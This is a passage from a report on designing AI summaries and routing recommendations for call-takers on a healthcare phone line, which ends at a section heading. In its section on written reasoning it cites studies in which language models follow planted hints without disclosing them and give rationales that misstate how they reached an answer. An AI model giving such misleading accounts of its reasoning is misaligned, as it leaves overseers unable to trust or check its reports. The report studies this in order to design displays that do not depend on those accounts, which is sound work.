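Splitting a summary into single claims matters because even a short phrase can contain several. "Muscle strain" implies that the caller has a symptom, that a muscle is causing it and that somebody has established this cause. The caller's words support only the first claim, but a single link on the whole phrase would make all three look supported. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a display in which the reader selects a sentence, then one claim within it, and sees the evidence for that claim alone. Software seems to be good at the splitting. When Zhou and colleagues split their summaries into 1.1 million statements,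 other models flagged only 0.22% of them as departing from the summary's meaning.

The next design choice is how much of the transcript to show. If the software shows only the words "pulled muscle", the reader misses both the "probably" and the mention of the stairs. Showing the whole minute makes the reader search for the relevant part while a caller waits. A sensible minimum is one complete sentence from the caller, plus the next one if it contains a correction.

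A second model usually checks whether the source supports the summary, but it also makes mistakes. Bedi and colleagues' software flagged 13.7% of the sentences in summaries of the doctor–patient conversations and caught 87.5% of the unsupported ones. But only 4.4% of the sentences were unsupported, so only about 28% of the flags were correct (0.875 × 4.4 ÷ 13.7). If about seven in ten flags are false alarms, call-takers will probably start ignoring them, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have done with their alerts.

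Where the evidence appears on the screen also matters. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians received summaries of heart patients' records, with references at the bottom to the original notes. The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling down to them, and suggested having them appear when the cursor passed over a statement.

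### Links that mislead

A link can lead to text that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that the sources in chatbots' answers sometimes misrepresent the original or don't exist at all. A phone line can exclude non-existent sources by allowing links only to its own transcript, but irrelevant ones are harder to exclude. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers against different kinds of evidence. One complained that passages retrieved for their similarity to the answer looked "more like a search result than provenance", and participants often went back to searching by keyword.

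*Detecting Citation Veneer* uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but are wrong or poorly supported. Such an answer may be worse than one with no link, since a reader who sees a link may assume that somebody has checked the claim.

Software can also write a statement first and look for a source afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, which support the statement, from faithful ones, which the model used to write it. For example, a model that has already learned the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" and then cite any document that agrees. This seems hard to correct through training. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested three models that developers had trained to search for information and answer correctly. Only one of 12 comparisons with the models they were built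 from showed a statistically significant change, and in that one the citations had become less faithful.

A call-taker should care more about whether the summary is correct than about which sentences the software used to write it. If the caller did say the chest felt tight, it hardly matters whether the software used that sentence. But software that adds links to the transcript after writing the summary searches for passages that agree with it, so it may miss a correction. If it wrote that the doctor applied a thumb splint, it could link to the mention of the splint and stop just before the doctor retracted the statement.

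A safer method is to choose the evidence first and write from it. Verma and colleagues had a model extract relevant details from the notes under fixed headings, then write the summary from those extracts. The model can still pick the wrong details, but it doesn't pick them to support a summary it has already written.

None of this helps when the transcript is wrong. The link then shows the error as a quotation from the caller, which makes it more convincing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found that none consistently produced error-free transcripts, and that repeated and missing words were common in some. Most missing words do no harm, but if a "no" is missing, the transcript can record a symptom the caller denied having.

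Linking the summary to the recording would let the call-taker hear what the caller said. This is useful for a callback or an audit, but during a live call it is probably quicker to ask the caller again than to listen to the recording while the caller is talking.

### Whether anyone opens them

People rarely open the sources cited in AI-generated answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with the system whose references attracted the most attention, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. They still generally rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5. Clicks are even rarer in ordinary web searching, where *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people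 clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview.

Call-takers might check sources more often than people searching the web, because a medical call matters much more than most searches. But the physicians in Verma and colleagues' study had the full record available and still relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions. This didn't measurably reduce their accuracy, which was 88.0% when they used the summary and 86.4% when they used the record. Skipping the links is a reasonable way to save time when summaries are usually right, but the links will then do little to help call-takers catch the few that are wrong.

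There is less evidence on whether opening a source helps people catch errors, and the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues couldn't establish whether it does. People who check can still miss errors. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Some products don't let staff open the source of a summary. Cisco's *Enhance your efficiency using AI-generated summaries*, a help page for its call-centre software, covers calls that an automated system transfers to a person. It tells staff to review the summary but describes no link to the transcript. The person taking over the call didn't hear the earlier conversation, so they can't check the summary against it.

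For the few statements that matter most, it is better to show the caller's words directly on the screen, so that call-takers don't have to open anything to see them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some people left part of the evidence unopened even though it was in the same window.

### Looking for what is missing

A source link starts from a statement in the summary, so it can't lead to something the summary leaves out. If every statement in "refill request; muscle strain" had a perfect link, a call-taker who checked only the refill would find nothing wrong. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study could notice omissions because they had been in the room, usually earlier that day, but a call-taker who receives a transferred call didn't hear the earlier conversation.

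Software also has trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues' companion study tested eight ways of asking an AI model to score notes, using pairs that were identical except for one error in one of the notes. The model gave the faulty note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission (counting ties as half). Guessing would give 50%.

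The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This gives it something specific to check, such as whether the note mentions the chest tightness, which a general question like "Is anything missing?" does not. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed more than six in ten of the notes with an omission. The researchers ran most of the checks with limited computing power, and a check that used more might do better.

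Bedi and colleagues tested whether showing possible omissions helps people check generated summaries. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews. Working alone, they found 50.4% of the important omissions. With the software's flags, they found 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. The share rises to 79.0% if it includes every important omission the software flagged, even those the clinician ignored. A review took about 11 minutes with or without the flags.

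The software also flagged about 15 sentences in an average doctor–patient conversation, too many to read during a six-minute call. Ranking the flags would shorten the list, but clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each of 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of these possible omissions clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 28.4%. A phone line can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding in advance which facts a summary must cover.

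### Fields that can say "not asked"

In *INSURE-Dial*, Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in another kind of healthcare call, where an AI system rang US insurers to check whether patients' plans covered their medicines. An auditor of these calls may need to know whether the staff confirmed the patient's identity before discussing the plan. A summary such as "Identity confirmed, plan active" doesn't show this, because it omits who asked, who answered and in what order.

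Kulkarni and colleagues argue that auditors can't rely on free-form summaries because the text can change between runs and its statements can't reliably be traced to specific parts of the call. They propose a fixed record instead. For each step, it marks separately whether someone asked and whether someone answered, and lists the numbers of the turns where this happened. A step that doesn't apply is marked "NA", such as checking a drug's price when the insurer has no record of the patient.

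The same marks would work well for symptoms:

| Asked? | Answered? | On the screen | What the call-taker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The answer, in the caller's words | Check that the words match the question |
| Yes | No | "Not stated" | Ask again, more simply |
| No | Yes | "Volunteered", with the caller's words | Ask for details |
| No | No | "Not asked" | Ask |

An ordinary summary can leave out chest pain because the caller denied it or gave no clear answer, or because the subject never came up. These situations call for different actions, and the fields let someone with no clinical training tell them apart.

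The software still has to fill in the fields correctly. On 50 real calls, the best small model in the main test found the right turns for 72.7% of steps, but got every step right in only 4% of calls. That is about the rate expected for a ten-step call if errors were independent (0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.04). When the researchers supplied the correct turns, the same model was 93.5% accurate per step at judging whether someone had given the required information.

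A passage that starts one turn late may omit the question an auditor needs to see. A call-taker would often manage with it if the neighbouring words are visible. Patients' calls are probably harder, though, because they rarely follow a fixed order. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test free-form summaries against their record, so they have no measurements to support their case against summaries. Their argument is still strong, because a free-form summary has no place to record that nobody asked a particular question.

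An invented answer is more dangerous than a blank field. The scribes in Fox and colleagues' census often filled gaps with specifics. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note gave it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. A field that reads "No chest pain" when it should read "Not asked" would discourage the call-taker from asking. The software should therefore show a "no" only alongside the question and the caller's answer.

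Fields also cover only what their designers thought of, and a list of them can easily narrow attention. The Norwegian nurses asked about location less reliably when their screen had no field for it. An "anything else the caller mentioned" field would help, though it would bring back some of the problems of free text.

### Quotations, red flags and reading back

Quoting symptoms verbatim is the simplest way to avoid misstating them. A quotation keeps the caller's hedges, negations and descriptions, and an ordinary program can confirm that it matches the transcript exactly. Quoting everything would turn the summary into a transcript, so it makes sense to quote symptoms and paraphrase the rest. The software could still quote the wrong sentence or cut a quotation short.

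A separate search for red flags should read the whole transcript rather than the summary, so that it can still find what the summary omits. A search for the word "chest" would have caught the invented caller's remark, but it would also flag "no chest pain" and "my mother's chest infection", and miss "it goes tight across here". A language model should handle such phrases better but less predictably, so a phone line might use both. False alarms are a small problem if the call-taker only has to ask the caller one question, but a large one if each alarm sends the call to a nurse.

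Reading the summary back is the only one of these remedies that uses the caller's knowledge. It can reveal a misheard word, someone else's medicine or a symptom missing from the summary. None of the studies above tested it, but reading back a sentence or two takes about ten seconds. On its help page, Cisco tells staff to confirm the customer's identity before disclosing anything from a summary, which matters even more when the summary is medical.

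The wording of the question matters too. The invented caller thinks the problem is a pulled muscle, so would readily confirm "muscle strain". Asking "You said your chest goes tight on the stairs. Is that right, and has anything else been bothering you?" lets the caller correct the facts without asking them for a diagnosis.

### The invented call, rewritten

With these changes, "refill request; muscle strain" might become:

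| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wants | Repeat prescription |
| Symptom (red flag) | "My chest goes tight on the stairs, probably a pulled muscle" |
| Cause | Not established. Pulled muscle is the caller's guess |
| Not asked | Chest pain now, breathlessness, fainting, other symptoms |

This takes about nine seconds to read at 240 words a minute, compared with one second for the original. It exposes several errors, but each type can still get through:

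| Error | What the new version shows | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The tight chest, and the questions nobody asked | The caller mentions something outside the fields, such as having stopped a heart medicine |
| Lost hedge | "Probably", in the quotation | The software cuts the quotation short |
| Wrong speaker or person | Whose guess the pulled muscle was | The caller was talking about a husband or wife in an earlier sentence |
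| Negation lost or added | The caller's own yes or no | The transcript lacks the "no" |
| Invention | A symptom with no quotation to support it | The software attaches a related but irrelevant quotation |
| Transcription error | Nothing directly | The wrong words appear as a quotation |

Suppose the software had transcribed the caller's remark as "I'm just so tired on the stairs, probably a pulled muscle". The quotation would be wrong, and a search for "chest" would find nothing. A call-taker might wonder why a pulled muscle would make someone tired, but could easily miss this when hurried. But the screen would still show "Not asked: chest pain now", because that entry depends on which questions the voice system asked, not on how accurately the software transcribed the answers. If the call-taker asks about chest pain, the caller can mention the tight chest again.

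## Explaining a routing recommendation

A call-taker who sees the recommendation "pharmacy queue" can accept it, ask the caller another question, escalate to a clinician, or override it and send the caller elsewhere. A paragraph on why the software recommended the pharmacy helps little with these actions, so it makes sense to first work out what information each action requires and then design the screen to show it.

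### What each action needs

| Action | What the call-taker has to settle | What the explanation must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Whether the route depends on something the caller really said | The deciding fact, in the caller's words |
| Ask another question | Which question is worth ten seconds | The missing fact, and what each answer would do to the route |
| Escalate | Whether a clinician has to take this call | A trigger the call-taker can hear, and whom to transfer to |
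| Override | Whether the software has a fact wrong, and what the call-taker may change | The facts it used, and the changes the call-taker's role allows |

To decide whether to accept a recommendation to route a call as a refill request, the call-taker needs the fact that rules out a more urgent route, such as the caller's "no" to a question about chest pain. The explanation "caller asked for a refill" is not enough on its own, because it is true of every refill call, including the dangerous ones.

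Whether a call-taker may override a recommendation depends partly on their authority. An unlicensed call-taker can reasonably correct a fact ("that's the husband's medicine") and let the software recalculate, or choose a more urgent route than the recommended one. Choosing a less urgent route is a clinical decision, so the screen should offer a transfer to a nurse instead. This restriction makes the nurse line busier.

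Call-takers can do all of this without knowing how the model works. But the explanation has to be faithful, because confirming a fact tests the recommendation only if that fact helped produce it.

### Four sources of a reason

| Source | What it might show in the invented call | Faithful? | What an unlicensed reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage rule | "Refill request, no red flag recorded" | Yes, if the rule chose the route | Whether the recorded answers are right |
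| Influential words | "Refill" and "muscle" highlighted | Roughly | Whether the caller said the words and meant them that way |
| Similar past calls | Three refill calls that went to the pharmacy | Only if the software chose the route by comparing calls | Whether the calls look alike |
| Written rationale | "Routine refill with minor muscular discomfort" | Unknown for any one call | Whether it contradicts what the caller said |

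A triage rule applies when the recorded answers meet its conditions, and the program can show which rule it used. The call-taker can't judge whether the rule is medically sound, but clinicians can check that before launch. The recorded answers are the weak point. If a language model filled in "no red flag" because it missed the caller's mention of a tight chest, the screen will correctly show the rule that was used, but the recommendation will be bad.

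Highlighting can show call-takers which words in a transcript influenced a classifier, a program that has learned from past calls how to sort new ones. Amann and colleagues suggest a method called LIME for the Copenhagen alerts. LIME deletes different words from the transcript, reruns the classifier on each altered version and fits a simple formula that gives every word a weight. The formula only approximates the classifier, whereas *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), which shows LIME applied to a medical note, calls for weights that reflect the actual decision process. Highlighting also can't show that a question was never asked, because it only marks words that are in the transcript.

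To find similar past calls, software turns each call into a list of numbers and looks for stored calls with the closest lists. Showing those calls accurately explains the recommendation if the route is their most common destination; otherwise, they are only illustrations. Calls tend to match on their main topic, so the closest matches for the invented call would mostly be ordinary refills. A record that a past call "went to the pharmacy" also shows only where a call-taker sent it, which may have been a mistake.

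A written rationale is the easiest kind of explanation to build, since the developer only has to ask the language model for one, but it is also the hardest to trust.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. They biased the prompts, for example by reordering the answer options in the worked examples. The review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option the bias favoured, and their explanations never mentioned the reordering.

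The same review describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal activity showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether AI models disclose what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

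Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user. A caller who says "probably a pulled muscle" is supplying a hint of roughly this kind, and a rationale that begins "symptoms are consistent with muscular discomfort" would not show that the idea came from the caller.

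Many models also generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and a call-taker would normally see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Counting keywords is a crude measure, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. But that difference is much smaller than the 59-point gap between the hidden reasoning and the answers.

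*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt included a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. In a test much like Turpin's, placing the right answer in the same position in every example had almost no effect, so these models may no longer have that older weakness.

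The researchers also had each model quote the words behind each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. Removing a concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time, and removing a cited symptom changed it 19.2% of the time.

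Those percentages make the reasons look worse than they are. If a caller reports a tight chest, breathlessness and an aching arm, deleting any one of them should leave the recommendation at "ambulance", even though all three were real reasons for it. This may also explain why removals in Bolla and colleagues' study changed right answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). They suspect that models take shortcuts to right answers, but questions with several clear clues would produce the same pattern.

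A developer can run a better version of the test on past calls by deleting all the stated reasons from a transcript at once. If the recommended route stays the same, it probably depends on something else. The developer should also rerun the unchanged transcripts, because answers vary by chance. In Bolla and colleagues' study, repeated runs of an unchanged question gave the same answer between 73% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

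*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as in a long calculation. It also cites evidence that models can settle on an answer and then keep generating reasoning. This probably happens in routing, because choosing between six destinations for a refill request is easy for a language model.

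Readers are unlikely to spot the difference. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' replies to 30 patients' questions. The physicians rated some models clearly above others, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The panel was small, but a call-taker without clinical training is in the same position as the laypeople and has less time.

### Computing the route from stated criteria

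The alternative is to let the language model read the call and leave the routing to a short list of rules. The model fills in the fields described earlier (asked, answered, and the caller's words), and an ordinary program applies the rules to them. This invented set is only an illustration and would need clinicians' approval:

1. Chest pain or tightness now: emergency ambulance.
2. Chest pain or tightness recently: nurse, immediately.
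3. Any red-flag question unanswered: no route yet, ask it.
4. Refill request, and "no" to every red-flag question: pharmacy queue.

The program checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that fits. In the invented call, the caller has mentioned a tight chest on the stairs but nobody has asked about it since, so rule 2 applies and the call goes to a nurse.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) uses an imaginary clinic to illustrate the advantage of a simple formula over a chat assistant. Staff give the assistant a patient's details, and it recommends the fast track, citing the patient's age and heart tracing. When a blood test for heart damage changes from "pending" to "elevated", the assistant's recommendation and rationale both change, but staff can't check the change against a fixed set of factors. With the formula, they could see how the new test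 result affected the recommendation. When one staff member asks what would change the decision, only the formula gives an answer that staff can rely on.

With rules, software can answer that question by trial. Let R(x) be the route for the known facts x. For each unanswered question u, the program fills in every possible answer a and looks for a different route:

$$Q = \{\,u : R(x, u=a) \neq R(x) \text{ for some answer } a\,\}$$

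Q is the list of questions worth asking. In the invented call, "Is your chest tight now?" belongs on it because a "yes" triggers rule 1, while a "no" leaves the caller with the nurse. Testing each answer to six unanswered yes-or-no questions separately takes 12 trials. Sometimes only two answers together would change the route. Trying all 64 combinations would catch those cases and still take a computer no noticeable time. Amann and colleagues point out that, for a complex model, useful "what if" examples can be hard to find and take a lot of computation.

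Clinicians have to write the rules, test them and keep them up to date, and the rules will miss combinations that nobody foresaw. If the list gets long enough, people can no longer follow it. One compromise is to run a language model alongside the rules and allow it to raise the urgency of a call but never lower it. The screen can then show the words the model flagged, labelled as a second check.

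The displayed reason should use fixed wording attached to each rule. The clinic example includes a warning that adding a chat assistant to a simple formula can obscure how the formula works. Asking a language model to turn "rule 2" into a friendly paragraph likewise obscures the reasoning that the rules were meant to make clear.

### The time budget

At 240 words a minute, a text of w words takes

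$$t = \frac{60\,w}{240} = \frac{w}{4} \text{ seconds}$$

so every four words cost a second. The first three formats in the table come from the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, and the last column uses the median of 325 seconds for NHS triage.

| Format | Words | Reading time | Share of a 325-second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of five diagnoses | 209 | 52 seconds | 16% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 47 seconds | 15% |
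| Bare answer | 63 | 16 seconds | 5% |
| Short format | 40 | 10 seconds | 3% |

Over 1,000 calls, the step-by-step text would take about 13 hours of staff time to read and the short format just under three. These are minimums, because a call-taker reads while listening to the caller. At half the speed, 189 words would take more than a quarter of the call. Even the bare answers in the trial ran to 63 words, partly because some paraphrased the case.

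Forty words is a judgement about what a line can afford. It leaves room for ten seconds of reading and another ten to ask a question and hear the reply, about 6% of the call in all. The actions decide how to spend the words:

| Line on the screen | Words | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3 | Accepting |
| The one or two facts it rests on | 11 | Accepting, or overriding if a fact is wrong |
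| What is unknown | 5 | Asking |
| The question that would change the route, and the new route | 14 | Asking |
| When to escalate | 7 | Escalating |

The format has no room for a confidence percentage. However good its calibration, a percentage doesn't tell the call-taker what to ask.

### Reasons for and against

In the small trial by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. On problems they said they couldn't solve, their accuracy was 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 51.2% with one-sided ones. A full argument for each side would exceed the time budget, so the short format gives the case against the recommendation in the lines on what is unknown and what would change the route.

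Asking a language model to produce an objection every time is also risky. It will produce one for every call, including hundreds of routine refills, and call-takers will either stop reading the objections or send everybody to a nurse. Rules avoid this problem because the screen shows an opposing fact or a missing answer only when it could change the route.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

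Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they see the software's choice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs. Some participants decided before seeing the advice and could then revise, some had to click to see it, and some waited 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

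When the AI was wrong, people using these designs chose correctly 27% of the time, compared with 8% when the advice and its explanation appeared immediately. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The researchers found no significant differences between the three designs. People tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice.

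Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with the designs and 56% without. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, those averages imply that people did about five points worse with the designs when the AI was right (67% against 72%). Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe people relying less on correct advice. On a line whose software is right on 900 of 1,000 calls, the same changes would mean 19 more good decisions where the software was wrong and 45 fewer where it was right. The designs would then be worth using if a mistake when the software is wrong is more than 2.4 times as bad as a mistake when it is right. A missed heart problem is surely that much worse than an unnecessary transfer, but the five-point loss comes from rounded averages and is very uncertain.

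Newer tests give conflicting results on whether people should make their own judgment before seeing the advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised trainee teachers to judge classroom problems either before or after seeing AI advice. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When it was right, their odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13), so judging first may reduce accuracy in that case, but the trial did not detect a reduction.

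*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from having doctors give their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Among 70 US doctors working on difficult diagnoses, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which early suggestions helped doctors more than late ones.

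The quality of the advice probably explains much of this. Half of the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading, while the AI in the doctors' trial, working alone, scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. Deciding first protects people from bad advice but may also keep them from using some good advice, so it suits software that is often wrong or whose rare mistakes are very serious.

In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors who decided first then pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that it didn't, and that the doctors' answers influenced its opinion. Developers of software for a phone line should therefore keep the call-taker's first impression out of its input. Otherwise, the software may agree with the call-taker only because their impression influenced it.

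One possible compromise is to hide the recommendation until the call-taker clicks a button. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, gave 80 people this option while they judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants asked for the advice in 26.5% of trials and followed it more readily when they had asked for it. Overall accuracy was no better than when the advice was always visible.

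The least encouraging result comes from a task closer to call-taking, deciding whether psychiatric patients are at risk of violence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into these decisions. The designs did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so they may also work poorly for call-takers who are tired late in a shift.

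*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that all these designs explain only the machine's choice, and that support should be built around the options a person is weighing. That approach suits a nurse, but a service advisor who has to weigh evidence for "muscle strain" against evidence for angina is being asked to make a diagnosis.

For the same reason, an unlicensed call-taker shouldn't have to choose a route before seeing the recommendation. They can record an observation instead. For example, the recommendation could stay hidden until the call-taker has asked "What can we help with, and is anything bothering you today?" and ticked whether the caller mentioned a symptom. This takes attention but no medical knowledge, and it gives the call-taker something to compare with the recommendation. The idea is untested. Callers might like it too, since in *Effects of Type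 and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in a fictional scenario made an assessment before looking at the AI's output.

### Confirmation questions and withheld routes

A phone line can also require a question before every transfer to a low-urgency queue. The Copenhagen protocol similarly required one after an alert, though the trial didn't test that question separately. The call-taker has to ask the caller the question rather than answer it themselves.

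The call-taker time needed to find a missed symptom is easy to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 callers requesting a refill has a chest symptom that the software missed, and that a ten-second question identifies 80% of them. Finding each one then takes 10 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes. Most managers would accept that to keep a caller with a possible heart problem out of the pharmacy queue. If only one caller in 10,000 has the symptom, finding each one takes about 35 hours, and it might be better to have the voice system ask the question.

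The last option is to withhold the route until the key facts are known. Amann and colleagues propose a version of this for emergency calls, in which software that can't process a caller's dialect well enough would alert the dispatcher and make no prediction. They didn't test it in their study. Missing facts should block only the less urgent routes. A caller who reports chest pain shouldn't wait while someone fills in the remaining fields, which is why rules 1 and 2 come before rule 3.

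If the voice system never asks about symptoms, rule 3 will withhold the route on nearly every refill call. Call-takers would then read out the same question all day, and some would start skipping it. It would be better for the voice system to ask the red-flag questions before it transfers the call, so that withheld routes are unusual enough for call-takers to notice.

### The invented call, with a new recommendation

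The original screen showed "pharmacy queue" and "94% confidence". Under the four rules, it would show this:

| Line | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Send to | Nurse, now |
| Because | "My chest goes tight on the stairs, probably a pulled muscle" |
| Not known | Whether it is tight now |
| Ask | "Is your chest tight or painful now?" Yes: emergency ambulance |
| Fetch a nurse if | No clear answer, or caller refuses transfer |

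Without the labels, which call-takers will soon stop reading, this explanation is 35 words and takes about nine seconds to read. The caller's guess stays in the quotation because cutting it would misreport what the caller said, but no rule uses it, so it can't lower the urgency. The caller doesn't go back to the pharmacy queue, whatever the answer to the question. The caller rang for a prescription and may well object, so the call-taker should be able to promise that the transfer will include the refill request.

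If the software had misheard the remark as "I'm just so tired on the stairs", rules 1 and 2 would not apply. Rule 3 would then produce a different screen:

| Line | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Send to | No route yet |
| Because | Red-flag questions not asked |
| Not known | Chest symptoms, breathlessness, fainting |
| Ask | "Any chest pain or tightness, trouble breathing or fainting lately?" Yes: nurse. No: pharmacy |
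| Fetch a nurse if | No clear answer, or caller refuses to answer |

Here the answer to the question determines whether the caller is sent to the pharmacy or a nurse. If the caller mentions the tight chest, the call-taker records it and the first screen appears. Asking about three symptoms in one question saves time, but a caller in a hurry may answer only about the last one. Asking about the chest separately would be more cautious, but would take five seconds longer.

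## Working out what regulators require

Changing the invented call's recommendation from "pharmacy queue" to "Nurse, now" may also change which laws apply to the software. Sending a refill request to the pharmacy is office work, but sending a caller to a nurse because of a tight chest requires judging symptoms. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain all take more interest in software that does this.

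A buyer can classify a tool by asking what its output is for, who reads it and how urgent the decision is. All three matter in the United States. In the EU the reader's qualifications make little difference, and in Great Britain a lot depends on what the supplier claims the product is for.

### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is lightly corrected and is dated 29 January. It isn't binding, but it shows how FDA intends to apply the law.

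Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

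Software that looks for symptoms in a transcript probably meets criteria 1 and 2, but a voice system that diagnosed bronchitis from the sound of a caller's cough would not, because FDA treats the sound as a signal.

Under criterion 3, software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. FDA accepts a list of options. A single, specific recommendation normally fails the criterion, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgical specialist. The same software would remain under FDA's oversight if it handled acute back pain after an injury, which may need immediate treatment.

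A routing recommendation usually names one destination, so it would depend on this concession. A supplier could show a list instead, but that might make the display worse. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of GPT-4's lists.

### What FDA recommends showing

Criterion 4 is about explanation. FDA recommends four sorts of information, which can appear in the software itself or in its labelling, such as the manual. For the rule-based routing tool in the invented call, they might look like this:

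| FDA recommends giving | Where it could go | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended user and the intended patients | Manual | "For nurses taking non-urgent calls from adult patients" |
| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | Manual | The red-flag questions, and how to record an unclear answer |
| How the developer built and tested the software, with the data and results | Manual | The routing rules, who approved them and how they performed on past calls |
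| Facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected | Screen | The caller's words, and "Not known: whether it is tight now" |

Only the last row needs display space during the call. The FDA also wants developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader, so a 40-word display with more detail available is compatible with the guidance. The list doesn't include a confidence percentage for each case.

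The FDA adds that professionals should be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to a guideline. This is easy when a program applies written rules, but much harder when a language model picks the route and then writes a reason for it, because that reason may not reflect how the model made its choice.

A large training set does not make up for missing information. One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctors have enough time and training to assess it. It still fails criterion 4 because they can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

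### Readers without a licence

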